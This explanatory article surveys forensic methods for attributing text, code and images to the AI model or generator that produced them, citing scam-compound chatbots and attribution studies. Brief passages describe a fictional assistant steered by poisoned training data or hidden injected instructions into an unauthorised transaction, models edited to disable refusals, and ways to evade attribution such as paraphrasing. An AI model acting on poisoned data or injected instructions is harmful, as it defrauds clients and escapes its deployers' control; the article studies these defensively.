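# Forensic identification of AI systems from their behaviour and internal activations

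## What does it mean to identify an AI system?

Forensic identification of AI systems means establishing which system produced an output, runs behind a service or caused an incident. The evidence may be the system's text, its answers to test questions, its operating records or the numbers inside it. This work is part of AI forensics, which *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics* (Baggili and Behzadan, 2019) named and first defined as the tools and procedures for collecting, analysing and reporting digital evidence about failures of AI systems, to a standard a court could accept. (Other writers use the same phrase to mean using AI in ordinary digital investigations.) One branch the 2019 paper proposed is "model ballistics", which aims to identify a model's type and maker. The name comes from the police work of tracing a weapon to its type and owner.

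Scam software from Southeast Asia illustrates the practical problem. In *Deceptive by Design*, a report for the nonprofit C4ADS, Di Girolamo (2026) examined tools that workers in scam compounds in Myanmar and the Philippines used to write to their targets. The sellers advertised on Telegram and took cryptocurrency. One claimed to be a Singaporean company, but no such company appears in Singapore's register. A victim sees only the messages and may not be able to tell from them that a machine is involved. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) tested a language model that posed as a human for seven days and concluded that such models can sustain the pretence convincingly.

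C4ADS learned more by downloading some of the software and reading its code. One product, KT Smart Translation, contained a chatbot that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to help a scammer play a role. Another, SCRM Champion, publicly listed a connection to OpenAI, but encrypted code hid which models it called. CloudSeven, which overseers use to monitor the workers, could switch between more than 20 models and providers. Even the GPT-4 finding does not show which model, if any, wrote a particular message to a victim.

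### Three different questions

Someone who asks "which AI was it?" may want to know which model produced a given output or which model is running behind a service. In the first case, the investigator may have only a fixed output to examine, perhaps a single message. In the second, the investigator can usually send the service probes, which are inputs chosen because the responses help to identify the system. The result holds only for the day of the test, so it may not identify the model that wrote an earlier message. An operator with CloudSeven's range of models could have switched models in between.

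Whether a system caused an incident is a further question. In *Towards AI Forensics*, Schneider and Breitinger (2020) asked whether the AI "did it", and why, with a scam chatbot among their opening examples. They proposed comparing how likely the suspect system was to make the observed decisions with how likely other models were to make them. They tried this on image-recognition networks in an invented drone attack. The comparison matters because a message the suspect would probably have written is weak evidence if ten other models would probably have written it too.

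Even when investigators know which AI system produced an output, they may not know what caused an incident. The KT chatbot, for example, suggests replies, but a person decides whether to use them. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) works through a fictional case in which a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be tampered training data, a corrupted document that the assistant retrieved, instructions that an attacker hid in its input, a model update, or weak controls on its transaction tool. If the cause was a corrupted document, the firm may have been running the model it thought it was, and that model may have worked as designed.

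### How a language model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software then draws one token from that distribution (called sampling), adds it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws less probable tokens. At temperature 0, it always takes the most probable one.

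The model calculates the probabilities using its weights, which are numbers learned in training that stay fixed from one input to the next. A large model has billions of them. Activations are the values that the model's internal units take while it processes a particular input, and they are lost unless someone records them. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, which changes its weights. Quantisation stores each weight with less precision, for instance in 4 bits instead of 16, which saves memory and slightly changes the model's behaviour.

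An AI service can give different outputs for the same input even when sampling, the obvious cause, is turned off. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He sent an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

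The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1. A busy server processes more requests together than a quiet one, which changes the order of the additions and slightly shifts the probabilities. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a slight shift is enough to change which one is chosen, and all the text after it can then differ. He's team got 1,000 identical answers by forcing a fixed order. In a separate speed test, their improved version of that fix took 42 seconds for a job that normally takes 26, which is one reason not to expect commercial services to use it.

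The size of this effect varies by model and by token. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that, at temperature 0, GPT-4o mini gave different outputs about a quarter of the time and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 less than a tenth of the time. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that, with sampling on, the disturbance is negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between about 0.2 and 0.8. A suspect system may therefore be the source even if it fails to reproduce the disputed text word for word. A match on a short, predictable answer is also weak evidence, since most models will give that answer. Comparing patterns over many responses is more useful.

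### Levels of identity

A reasonable name for an AI system can be as general as "GPT-4" or as specific as "the support bot on this website, as configured last Tuesday".

| Level | What an answer looks like | What it can leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | Which of its models |
| Model family | GPT-4 | Which release |
| Version | One dated release | Whether someone fine-tuned or compressed it |
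| Exact weights | One particular set of numbers | Instructions, settings and tools |
| Deployment | Those weights with a system prompt, sampling settings and tools | Whether this deployment caused the incident |

The system prompt in the last row is a set of hidden instructions that a deployer gives the model before the user's messages. Tools are functions the model can call, such as a web search or a payment.

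C4ADS identified the developer of the model behind SCRM Champion and the model family behind the KT chatbot. A developer's name can be enough to act on. The news agency AP, which investigated the scam tools with C4ADS, shared information with OpenAI, and the company then banned three accounts that had been using its models to support online scams. For other purposes, even a precise model name is not specific enough. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that cloud providers may put a new version or a fine-tuned variant behind an unchanged name. OpenAI supplies a field called "system_fingerprint" to help users notice changes, but OpenAI sets the label itself and outsiders have to trust it.

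Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026), in *FLIPS*, measured how much harder identification is at the deployment level. They took 25 open-weight models and varied the temperature, system prompt and, for some models, quantisation, which gave 237 configurations. They then prompted each configuration for random sequences of two symbols. Language models are bad at producing random sequences, and a classifier can learn to tell them apart by how their sequences deviate from randomness. Compared with picking a configuration at random, the method got the underlying model wrong only 1% as often, but the quantisation 19% as often and the system prompt 25% as often.

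The right level depends on who needs the identification. Some of the 237 configurations were "abliterated" models, whose weights someone had edited to disable refusals of harmful requests. LLMmap, an earlier identification method, generally labels such a model as the original. A company looking for stolen copies of its model wants that answer, but the same answer would mislead a regulator who has approved the original and is now examining the uncensored version.

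### What the investigator can reach

How far down these levels an investigation gets depends largely on access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun found the field fragmented and organised it by access level. With black-box access, the investigator has only inputs and outputs, and can send probes, compare the answers with those of known models and time the responses. Grey-box access adds partial internals or deployment records, such as the system prompt, logs, retrieved documents and tool calls. The investigator can then read which model the software requested and replay recorded inputs. White-box access covers the weights and full internals, so the investigator can compare the weights directly with those of a reference model (a known model used as the standard of comparison) or record activations while the model processes the disputed input.

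In the fictional case of the financial assistant, the model's provider has white-box access and traces the steering to poisoned training examples. The firm that deployed the assistant has grey-box access and can show that the suspicious document alone does not reproduce the behaviour. An outside regulator with black-box access can demonstrate a pattern of harm but cannot distinguish between the possible causes, and then learns that the provider has already updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun grade these conclusions as high, medium and low confidence respectively. The grades are illustrative, not measured, but *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) cites test results in which white-box identification was markedly more reliable than black-box.

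Any outsider investigating a model that has since been updated faces the regulator's problem. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the missing remedy "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that links an observed behaviour to the exact model version and configuration that produced it. Without such a record, an outsider has to assume that the model being tested is the one that caused the harm.

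In practice, investigators often have access to some parts of a system but not others. C4ADS could read parts of the scam tools' code but had neither the models' weights nor the providers' records. The meanings of the terms for access have also changed. In 2020, Schneider and Breitinger used "white-box" to mean that the source code was available and "grey-box" to mean watching a compiled program's use of memory.

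### Candidates and error rates

Most identification methods compare a suspect system with a candidate set, a list of known models. In closed-set identification, the investigator knows that the true source is on the list, and the method only has to pick the best match. In open-set identification, the source may not be on the list, so the method must also be able to return "none of these". Incidents are usually open-set problems. For example, a scam message may have come from a model the scammer fine-tuned privately, or a human may have written it.

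Researchers score such tests by their true and false positive rates. Suppose a test scores five services on how closely they resemble model A. The two that really run model A score 0.9 and 0.6, and the other three score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. If the investigator declares a match above 0.5, they correctly identify both services that run model A, a true positive rate of 100%, but also wrongly identify one of the other three, a false positive rate of 33%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes the false match but misses one of the real ones. The AUC (area under the curve) summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen service that runs model A outscores a randomly chosen one that doesn't. This happens in five of the six possible pairs here, so the AUC is about 0.83. A test no better than chance would get 0.5 and a perfect one 1.

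In practice, identification is much less reliable in open sets than in closed ones. With 32 queries to each target, Richardeau and colleagues' method named the right configuration out of 237 in 77% of closed-set trials. When they left a tenth of the configurations off the list, the method flagged only 41% of the samples from these as unfamiliar and attributed the other 59% to configurations on the list. Only 23% of its "unfamiliar" verdicts were correct. Per 1,000 samples, about 96 came from missing configurations, and the method flagged about 40 of these while raising about 130 false alarms. False alarms can outnumber correct detections in this way whenever a test looks for something rare.

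This was a hard version of the task, because for 91% of the unfamiliar samples, the closest listed configuration differed in only one attribute, such as the system prompt. The AUC for spotting unlisted configurations rose from 0.69 to 0.85 when they differed from every listed one in at least two attributes. However, Richardeau and colleagues assumed an honest operator who does not try to detect the test and manipulate its result, an assumption that fits a scam compound poorly.

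### Fingerprints and watermarks

The biases a model shows when asked to choose at random are a fingerprint, which is a measurable pattern that nobody inserted and that helps distinguish the model from others. A developer inserts a watermark deliberately so that people can recognise the model or its outputs later. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ties this distinction to how an investigator checks each one. Checking a watermark requires a secret key and a matching detector. Because a fingerprint has no key, the investigator measures its similarity to a reference model, and the conclusion is probabilistic.

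Researchers use "fingerprint" and "watermark" inconsistently. One technique is to train a model to give a peculiar response to a secret trigger phrase. Liu and colleagues found this called "instructional fingerprinting" in one paper and "backdoor watermarking" in another. By their definition it is a watermark, because someone put the response into the model.

A watermark helps an investigator only if the developer added it before the incident, and its absence proves little, since a scammer can choose a model that has none. Fingerprints don't require this preparation, but nobody designed them to last. Frequent em-dashes, for example, are a crude fingerprint. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes scam operations, probably based in Cambodia, that prompted the model to leave em-dashes out of its messages, possibly because people had begun to read them as a sign of AI.

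## Can a text alone show which model wrote it?

An investigator who has only a finished text must rely on features such as word choice and formatting. If the text is several hundred words long and came from a model made by Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, the best current methods almost always identify the developer. They rarely identify the exact version, and they often attribute text from other developers' models to one of those three companies.

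### Why models write differently

Developers train a language model in two stages. Pretraining produces a base model, which learns to predict text from large collections of web pages and other documents. Post-training then teaches the base model to answer requests in the way its developer wants. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared the outputs of four small open-weight models from different developers before and after post-training. They trained classifiers, programs that sort texts by source, on these outputs. The classifiers named the right model 87.3% of the time for the base versions and 96.3% for the post-trained versions, against 25% for guessing.

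Formatting habits come mostly from post-training. Sun and colleagues replaced every word with "xxx" and kept only formatting such as headings, bold type and lists. A classifier could still identify the source of 77.7% of the texts from post-trained models, but only 38.5% of those from base models.

Word choice carries even more information. When Sun and colleagues removed the punctuation from answers by five commercial chat services and put the words in random order, a classifier's accuracy fell only from 97.1% to 88.9%. Shuffling the letters instead cut accuracy to 39.1%. So a classifier can do well with little more than the words a text contains. In this test, ChatGPT often used "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude often used "according to" and "based on".

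Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a base model, Qwen2.5-7B, on answers written by Llama and another copy on answers written by Gemma. A classifier told the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. Style evidently depends heavily on the examples a developer uses after pretraining, which is also why distillation can make one company's model write like another's.

Sampling settings leave a much weaker trace in a text than the model itself does. When Sun and colleagues ran one Llama model at five temperatures, a classifier picked the right temperature 37.9% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

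### Training a classifier on known outputs

The most direct method needs a set of candidate models and many outputs from each. For their main test, Sun and colleagues sent the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and collected 11,000 answers from each. They built a classifier from an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers, and a final layer that turns those numbers into a score for each candidate. They trained the classifier on 10,000 answers per candidate to give the true source the highest score. It correctly identified the source of 97.1% of the answers they had held back, 1,000 per candidate.

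Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to tell apart the four small post-trained models using answers to one collection of prompts, then tested them on answers to three other collections, two of which came from real users' conversations. Accuracy stayed between 88% and 99%, so the classifiers were not just memorising the topics of the training prompts. Closely related models were much harder to separate. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, the classifier picked the right one 59.8% of the time, against 25% for guessing.

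These are closed-set results, meaning the classifier must choose one of the models it was trained on, even if none of them wrote the text. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on answers from five of six models, then tested it on answers from the sixth. When Grok was the model left out, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. Someone who saw only that attribution would have no sign that it was wrong.

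One remedy is to let the method withhold an answer. Bitton, Bitton and Nisan (2025), in *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained three classifiers with different designs on different texts, and accepted a verdict only when all three agreed. On 200,000 texts from four model families (Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI's models), the classifiers disagreed about 1% of the time. When they agreed, the false positive rate was 0.04%. The researchers work for Copyleaks, which sells AI-detection software.

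Bitton and colleagues also tested four models from outside those families. The three classifiers did not all agree on 99.3% of phi-4's texts and 100% of Grok-1's, which is the right outcome for unlisted models. Sun and colleagues' classifier, which had to pick a listed model, attributed most of phi-4's texts to ChatGPT or DeepSeek. Requiring agreement is only a partial safeguard, because all three classifiers may make the same mistake if an unlisted model writes very much like a listed one. The 0.04% figure doesn't cover that case, since it was measured only on texts from listed families.

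### Scoring a text with another model

Collecting thousands of samples from every candidate is often impractical. Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wrote the Book?*, developed a method called TRACE that can work with a handful of long samples. They focused on books because people have begun to sell machine-written ones under false pretences. Their test collection, GhostWriteBench, contains 325 books by ten models. The books average 49,000 words.

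TRACE uses a second, unrelated language model as a measuring instrument. Shetty and colleagues chose the smallest version of GPT-2, an old model that runs cheaply. The method has four steps:

1. GPT-2 reads the book and, at each point, gives every possible next token a probability *p*.
2. The software calculates the entropy of those probabilities, −Σ *p* log *p*, which measures how unpredictable the next token is. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 0 if one token is certain and 1 if two tokens are equally likely and all others impossible.
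3. It pairs each value with the one before it. Entropies of 0.2, 3.1 and 0.4 give the pairs (0.2, 3.1) and (3.1, 0.4). Plotted on a square, all the pairs from a book form a cloud, and its shape differs between models. GPT models tend to produce a rounder cloud than Gemini models.
4. It compares this cloud with the clouds of books whose source is known and picks the closest. If even the closest is not similar enough, the answer is "none of these".

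Shetty and colleagues also tried a version based on rank, the position of the actual next token in GPT-2's ordered list of predictions. This version did worse in almost every test.

The table shows results with 10 to 35 training books from each known model. F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1, combine the share of a model's books that a method finds with the share of its attributions to that model that are correct. If a book comes from an unlisted model, the method should reject it. The two versions of TRACE differ in how they compare clouds. The n-gram classifier counts short recurring sequences in the text, and DeTeCtive is a neural network trained to separate writing styles.

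| Method | Listed model, familiar genre | Listed model, new genre | Unlisted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE, comparing density | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| TRACE, comparing slope | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| N-gram classifier | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| DeTeCtive | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.49 |

With this much training material, TRACE has no advantage on listed models, and simple counting does better on new genres. TRACE does better when samples are scarce. With three to five books per model, its slope version scored 0.67 on familiar genres and 0.49 on new ones, while DeTeCtive scored 0.53 and 0.27. No method handled unlisted models well. The best score was 0.58, and it varied widely when Shetty and colleagues divided the books differently. Several of the rival classifiers tended to attribute an unlisted model's book to another model from the same developer, for example GPT-4.1's to GPT-5.1.

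TRACE was much better at rejecting human authors. Both entropy versions scored a perfect 1.00 on books by ten of them.

*MultiGhostBench* (2026) tested attribution on 928 books written by five models in six languages. When the training books were in one language and the disputed book in another, TRACE's score dropped to nearly zero. Classifiers built on neural language models did substantially better.

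### Asking a frontier model

The newest method needs no training texts. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave a text to a frontier model (one of the most capable available) and asked which AI had written it, including the developer, model family and version. They also told the model to list the features it had noticed, quote an example of each, identify which source each pointed to and how strongly, and then explain which features decided its answer. The model had no list of candidates, no sample texts and no web access.

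For the test, 34 models released by 11 labs between September 2024 and October 2026 each wrote 25 short stories, 25 news articles and 25 English opinion pieces. After a few refusals, 2,542 texts remained. The median length was about 2,000 words for stories, 900 for news and 1,000 for opinion pieces. Desai and colleagues had five models judge the texts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

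| Model asked | Exact model | Family | Lab | Lab, for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI texts | Lab, for the other eight labs' texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 10.7 | 41.0 | 59.9 | 99.8 | 35.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 5.8 | 31.6 | 49.7 | 97.8 | 19.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 7.1 | 27.9 | 44.8 | 97.5 | 12.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 0.1 | 7.9 | 22.6 | 58.8 | 0.2 |
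| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | 0.0 | 3.1 | 11.1 | 28.7 | 0.1 |

Three of the five models could identify texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost without error. GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" for nearly everything, so accuracy depends heavily on which model is asked. Even Fable 5.2's accuracy varied widely across the other eight labs. It recognised 92% of the texts by Mistral Large 3, about half of those from Alibaba's models and 2% of those from MiniMax's.

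The 98% to 99.8% in the table is the chance that a text from one of the big three labs gets the right label. An investigator needs to know how likely a given label is to be right. Fable 5.2 attributed 587 texts to Anthropic, and 51% of them came from Anthropic. It was right 39% of the time when it answered "OpenAI" and 79% of the time when it named one of the other eight labs, so its rarer answers were more reliable. These figures depend on the mix of texts, in which the other eight labs supplied 21 of the 34 models. If most of the texts came from OpenAI, the answer "OpenAI" would be right more often.

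The mistakes follow a pattern. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude, and most texts by xAI's Grok 4.7, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and MiniMax's two newest models to GPT. Fable 5.2 attributed 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of texts by Kimi K2.6 to Moonshot, but none by K3, the next release. This makes it less likely that the models were simply defaulting to a famous name when they couldn't identify the writer.

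Desai and colleagues checked this with Burrows' Delta, a traditional measure of style that compares how often writers use the most common words. They used 150 words and added 16 features of punctuation, sentences and formatting. The more closely a model's style resembled Claude's rather than GPT's, the more often the frontier models attributed its texts to Claude (a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match). Most of the errors therefore seem to reflect a real resemblance, which fits public reports that several of these labs trained models on Claude's or GPT's outputs.

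Frontier models are better at naming the exact version that wrote a text when that version has been public for longer. Opus 5.5 named the exact model for about half of the texts by the three models released before mid-2025, and for none of the texts by the 24 models released in 2026. Fable 5.2 did so for 64% of the texts by the three older models and for one of the 1,792 texts by the 2026 models. Both usually named an older model from the same lab instead. Desai and colleagues' explanation is that a frontier model learns what other systems' writing looks like from its training data, and a recent release has had little time to appear there.

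A lab's general style often carries over from one release to the next, so the lab can be easy to name when the version is not. Opus 5.5 named the right lab for 95% of texts by GPT-6.1 Sol and 99% of those by Gemini 4 Argon, although both models came out after it did. The explanations that it and the other models gave offer some idea of what they rely on. According to these explanations, GPT's news articles are full of hedges and flag gaps in the evidence, Claude's writing has dry wit and quiet endings, and Gemini's has stacked adjectives, clichés and invented quotations. They also mention punctuation, such as GPT's curly quotation marks and missing comma before "and" in a list, Claude's spaces around dashes, and Gemini's mix of curly and straight quotation marks. An editor or a messaging app could remove such punctuation cues without anyone intending to hide the source.

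The frontier models' accuracy fell far less than TRACE's when the language changed. Opus 5.5 named the right lab for 47.4% of 1,188 opinion pieces in seven languages other than English, including Hindi, Japanese and Polish, compared with 49.1% of the English ones.

A model's reported confidence is less useful. Fable 5.2 reported confidence below 50% for 771 of the 973 texts from the big three labs, yet it named the wrong lab for only two of the 973. The prompt asked for one confidence figure for the whole answer, including the version, so a low figure does not mean low confidence about which lab it was.

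### Generated code

The text recovered after an incident may be a program instead of prose. *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) reviews earlier research in which trained classifiers also worked well on code. Bisztray and colleagues (2025) identified with 95% accuracy which of five models had written a C program, and removing the comments lowered accuracy by about 7 percentage points. Tihanyi and colleagues (2026) reached 88–96% accuracy on JavaScript. With five candidate models, accuracy stayed above 90% even on minified code, which a tool has compressed by steps such as deleting spaces.

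Barkhordar and Thapa tested whether a model can identify which model wrote a piece of code. They gave the judge model two solutions to the same short Python exercise, named the two models that had written them, and asked which solution was, for example, Claude's. The best result was 82% correct, but a rule based only on solution length got 89% on the same pair of models. On two other pairs, every judge did worse than chance because the judges could distinguish the two styles but matched them to the wrong models.

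Most judges seem to have relied on superficial features, such as length and documentation. Barkhordar and Thapa wrote software that removes comments and descriptions from a program and gives its local variables neutral names, without causing it to fail its tests. On the cleaned code, ten of the twelve results they rechecked were no better than chance. A trained classifier could still separate most pairs, so the code contained evidence of its source that the judges had not used. The judges, including GPT-5, were older than the models in Desai and colleagues' study, and newer judges may do better.

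An early version of this experiment was flawed because the prompt listed the two models' names in the same order as their solutions. Most judges scored 86–99% from the order alone.

### Rewriting and editing

Someone who wants to hide the source of a text can have another model rewrite it. Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to rewrite the five chat services' answers and trained new classifiers on the results. Accuracy was 91.4% after paraphrasing and 91.8% after translation into Chinese. When each answer was reduced to a one-paragraph summary, accuracy was still 58.1%, compared with 20% for guessing. The models' answers evidently differ in content as well as wording.

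These figures are easy to overinterpret because the classifiers had trained on thousands of answers that the same tool had rewritten under the same instruction. An investigator rarely knows whether anyone rewrote a disputed text, let alone with what tool. Barkhordar and Thapa cite Tripto and colleagues (2024), who found that paraphrasing makes attribution less accurate and adds the paraphrasing model's own style. An investigator could therefore identify the tool that rewrote a text and miss the model that wrote it. This is a practical problem with scam messages, since products like KT Smart Translation exist to translate them.

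Some researchers have tried to make attribution depend less on exact wording. In *Show Me How You Reason and I'll Tell You Who You Are*, Kikteva, Romazanov and colleagues (2026) used software to extract the arguments in a text and represent them as a graph of how its claims and reasons connect. They trained a neural network to recognise each model by its graphs. This method beat Longformer, a more conventional text classifier, by up to 27 percentage points on texts that had been paraphrased or translated into another language and back, and by 19 points on texts from model versions that were not in the training data. Such a method needs text that contains an argument, and many chat messages don't contain one.

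Kulatilleke, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2026), in *T5-CSBoost*, added an objective to the training of a conventional text classifier. It pushes the classifier to represent texts from the same source as similar and texts from different sources as dissimilar. They report that this makes the classifier more robust to changes in words and characters, even very heavy ones.

Attribution is harder when a text has mixed authorship, such as a human draft edited by AI. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, compared texts that AI had written with human texts that AI had edited. Across eight models and five kinds of writing, AI-written texts had higher entropy and a more varied vocabulary than human ones. AI editing lowered the entropy of human texts and made their vocabulary only slightly more varied. Most attribution methods train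 on texts that a model wrote from scratch, which may therefore be a poor guide to the same model's editing. Shetty and colleagues tested only books with a single author.

Editing also makes it harder to tell whether a model was involved at all. Desai and colleagues' prompt assumed that an AI had written the text, so an investigator has to establish that first. In a separate test on 860 documents, Fable 5.2 correctly labelled the prose of every fully human text, 96.5% of fully AI-written texts, and 81.2% of human texts that an AI had rewritten or polished.

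### Short texts

Most of the evidence concerns texts much longer than a chat message. Shetty and colleagues say that adapting TRACE to texts under 10,000 tokens is an open problem. Desai and colleagues' test included only 29 texts under 500 words from the big three labs. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 named the right lab for all 29, which is encouraging but is little evidence of how they would do on a 20-word message.

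Sun and colleagues also tested their classifiers on only the beginning of each answer. Accuracy levelled off at about 256 tokens, and the first token alone gave roughly 50% accuracy on the five chat services. That token is informative because assistants have habitual openings, such as ChatGPT's "Certainly!" and "Sure!", but a model posing as a romantic partner has little reason to open a message that way.

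An investigator could combine all the messages from one conversation to get a longer text. This works best if one model wrote all of them, which is uncertain when a scammer has used a tool like CloudSeven or the KT chatbot.

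## Can an image, recording or video be traced to its generator?

A 1,024 × 1,024 image has over a million pixels, so it can carry far more evidence of its source than a 20-word message. Current methods almost always identify the right generator from a short list of open-weight ones if the image is unaltered. They are less accurate once someone has resized and compressed the file, and a match often points to a component that several generators share. Similar methods work on synthetic speech and, less reliably, on video.

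### Where the traces come from

The idea comes from camera forensics. Tiny manufacturing flaws make each camera's sensor respond slightly unevenly to light, which leaves the same faint pattern on every photo the camera takes. Investigators can use this pattern to match a photo to the camera that took it.

An image generator puts every picture through the same calculations. It typically starts from a small grid of numbers and enlarges it in steps, a process called upsampling. The same filters fill in the new pixels each time and tend to leave a pattern that repeats at regular intervals. The eye can't see this pattern, but a Fourier transform, which breaks an image down into waves of different frequencies, can reveal it as sharp peaks. *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models* (2022) reports strong peaks for every generative adversarial network (GAN) it examined.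 GANs are an older kind of generator, trained to produce images that a second network misclassifies as real.

### Averaging away the picture

Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues (2018), in *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?*, adapted the camera method to GANs. It has four steps:

1. A denoising filter *f* estimates the content of an image *X*, meaning the face or kitchen that it shows.
2. Subtracting this estimate leaves the residual, *R* = *X* − *f*(*X*), which looks like faint noise.
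3. The investigator averages the residuals of many images from one generator. Whatever differs from image to image tends to cancel out, and whatever the images share remains. This average is the generator's fingerprint. With 2 or 8 images it is still mostly noise, but with 512 it settles into a stable pattern.
4. The investigator correlates the questioned image's residual with each generator's fingerprint. This means shifting both sets of numbers so that they average zero, scaling them to the same length, multiplying them pixel by pixel and adding up the results. A perfect match gives 1 and unrelated patterns give about 0.

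Suppose images had only four pixels, and the fingerprints were (1, −1, 1, −1) for generator A and (1, 1, −1, −1) for generator B. If a questioned image had the residual (2, −2, 1, −1), the residual would have a correlation of 0.95 with A's fingerprint and 0 with B's.

Marra and colleagues tested fingerprinting on images from 20 GANs and two Nikon cameras. They used 512 images from each source to build its fingerprint and 488 for testing. The method attributed 90.3% of images correctly, and 90.1% after very light JPEG compression of the generated images.

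Soon afterwards, Yu, Davis and Fritz (2018), in *Attributing Fake Images to GANs*, replaced the fixed filter with a neural network that learned which traces to look for. The network had to decide whether an image was a real photo and, if not, which of four GANs had made it. It classified 99.4% of faces and 98.6% of bedrooms correctly, compared with 86.6% and 67.8% for Marra and colleagues' method.

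The learned fingerprints also distinguished between copies of the same GAN. Yu and colleagues trained ten copies on the same photos, changing only the random starting weights. The classifier still identified the right copy, or recognised a real photo, for 99.1% of faces. However, it had trained on 100,000 images from each source. Its accuracy also dropped to about 9%, the level of guessing, when they added noise to the images or applied heavier JPEG compression. Further training on compressed images raised accuracy on them to 88%. When several kinds of processing could occur together, further training only raised accuracy from 19% to 73%.

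### Asking a generator to reproduce the image

In most current image generators, a backbone creates a compressed version of the picture, and a decoder expands this into pixels. The decoder belongs to a variational autoencoder (VAE), which also has an encoder that does the reverse.

An investigator can also test a candidate generator by compressing the questioned image with its encoder and then expanding it with its decoder. An image that the decoder produced should return nearly unchanged, while an image from elsewhere should change more.

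A simple picture, such as a clear sky, is difficult to trace this way because it changes little whichever VAE processes it. *AEDR* (2025) therefore proposes running the image through the VAE twice and comparing how much each pass changes it. If the first pass changes an image by 10 units and the second by only 4, the image probably came from elsewhere and the first pass turned it into something that this decoder could have produced. Changes of 3 and 2.5 units would suggest that the image was already close to that form.

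Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution*, refined this approach. Their method, SpCon, also makes two passes, but it compares the changes separately for 16 frequency bands in each of three colour channels, giving a profile of 48 numbers instead of a single ratio. SpCon then checks whether this profile is more like those of the candidate's own images or those of images from other sources, using 100 reference images from each.

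Wang and colleagues tested SpCon on seven open-weight generators, including versions of Stable Diffusion and FLUX, with 500 images from each. It picked the right generator for 99.8% of untouched images, compared with 14% for guessing. They also sent 100 images from each generator through Telegram, WeChat and Facebook, which compress uploaded images. Accuracy on these was 87.2%, but only 63.4% when all of SpCon's reference images came from the candidate generator.

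Those figures come from a closed-set test. When Wang and colleagues tested one suspect at a time, with a threshold chosen to keep false positives to about 1%, SpCon recognised 99.8% of a generator's untouched images but only 66% of those from the three platforms. The false positive rate stayed below 1% in both cases, so compression mostly caused missed matches.

SpCon needs the candidate generator's VAE but not its backbone. This requirement is easy to meet for an open-weight model, but an outsider can't meet it for a commercial generator whose VAE is private. *Representation and Reference Selection in Training-Free Synthetic Image Attribution* (2026) describes two alternatives. If the service is still available, the investigator can use it to generate images similar to the questioned one and compare them with it. Otherwise, the investigator has to rely on images collected from the generator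 earlier.

### Compression, resizing and unfamiliar subjects

Mou, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected about 640,000 images for *ImageAttributionBench*, the largest recent comparison of classifiers. The images include real photos and the output of 31 generators, 14 of them commercial. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of four of the methods they tested. For the last column, they trained each method on pictures of one subject (cats, human faces or bedrooms) and tested it on other subjects.

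| Method | Untouched images | Shrunk to 0.25× | JPEG, quality 65 | New subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiFi-Net | 96.8 | 60.1 | 16.0 | 56.4 |
| PatchForensics | 93.8 | 60.2 | 14.6 | 69.9 |
| RepMix | 90.0 | 80.2 | 89.8 | 64.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 89.7 | 83.6 | 77.3 | 22.1 |

Accuracy on untouched images doesn't reliably predict accuracy on compressed ones. HiFi-Net and PatchForensics do best in the first column and worst in the third, probably because they rely on fine detail that JPEG compression discards. But RepMix, whose training blends features from different images, lost almost no accuracy under compression, and a newer method, Omni-DFA, fell only from 97.2% to 96.1%.

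The last column may matter more in practice. ResNet-50, a general-purpose image classifier, lost three-quarters of its accuracy on new subjects, which suggests it had partly learned how each generator draws cats or bedrooms. An investigator using such a classifier should train it on pictures similar to the disputed one.

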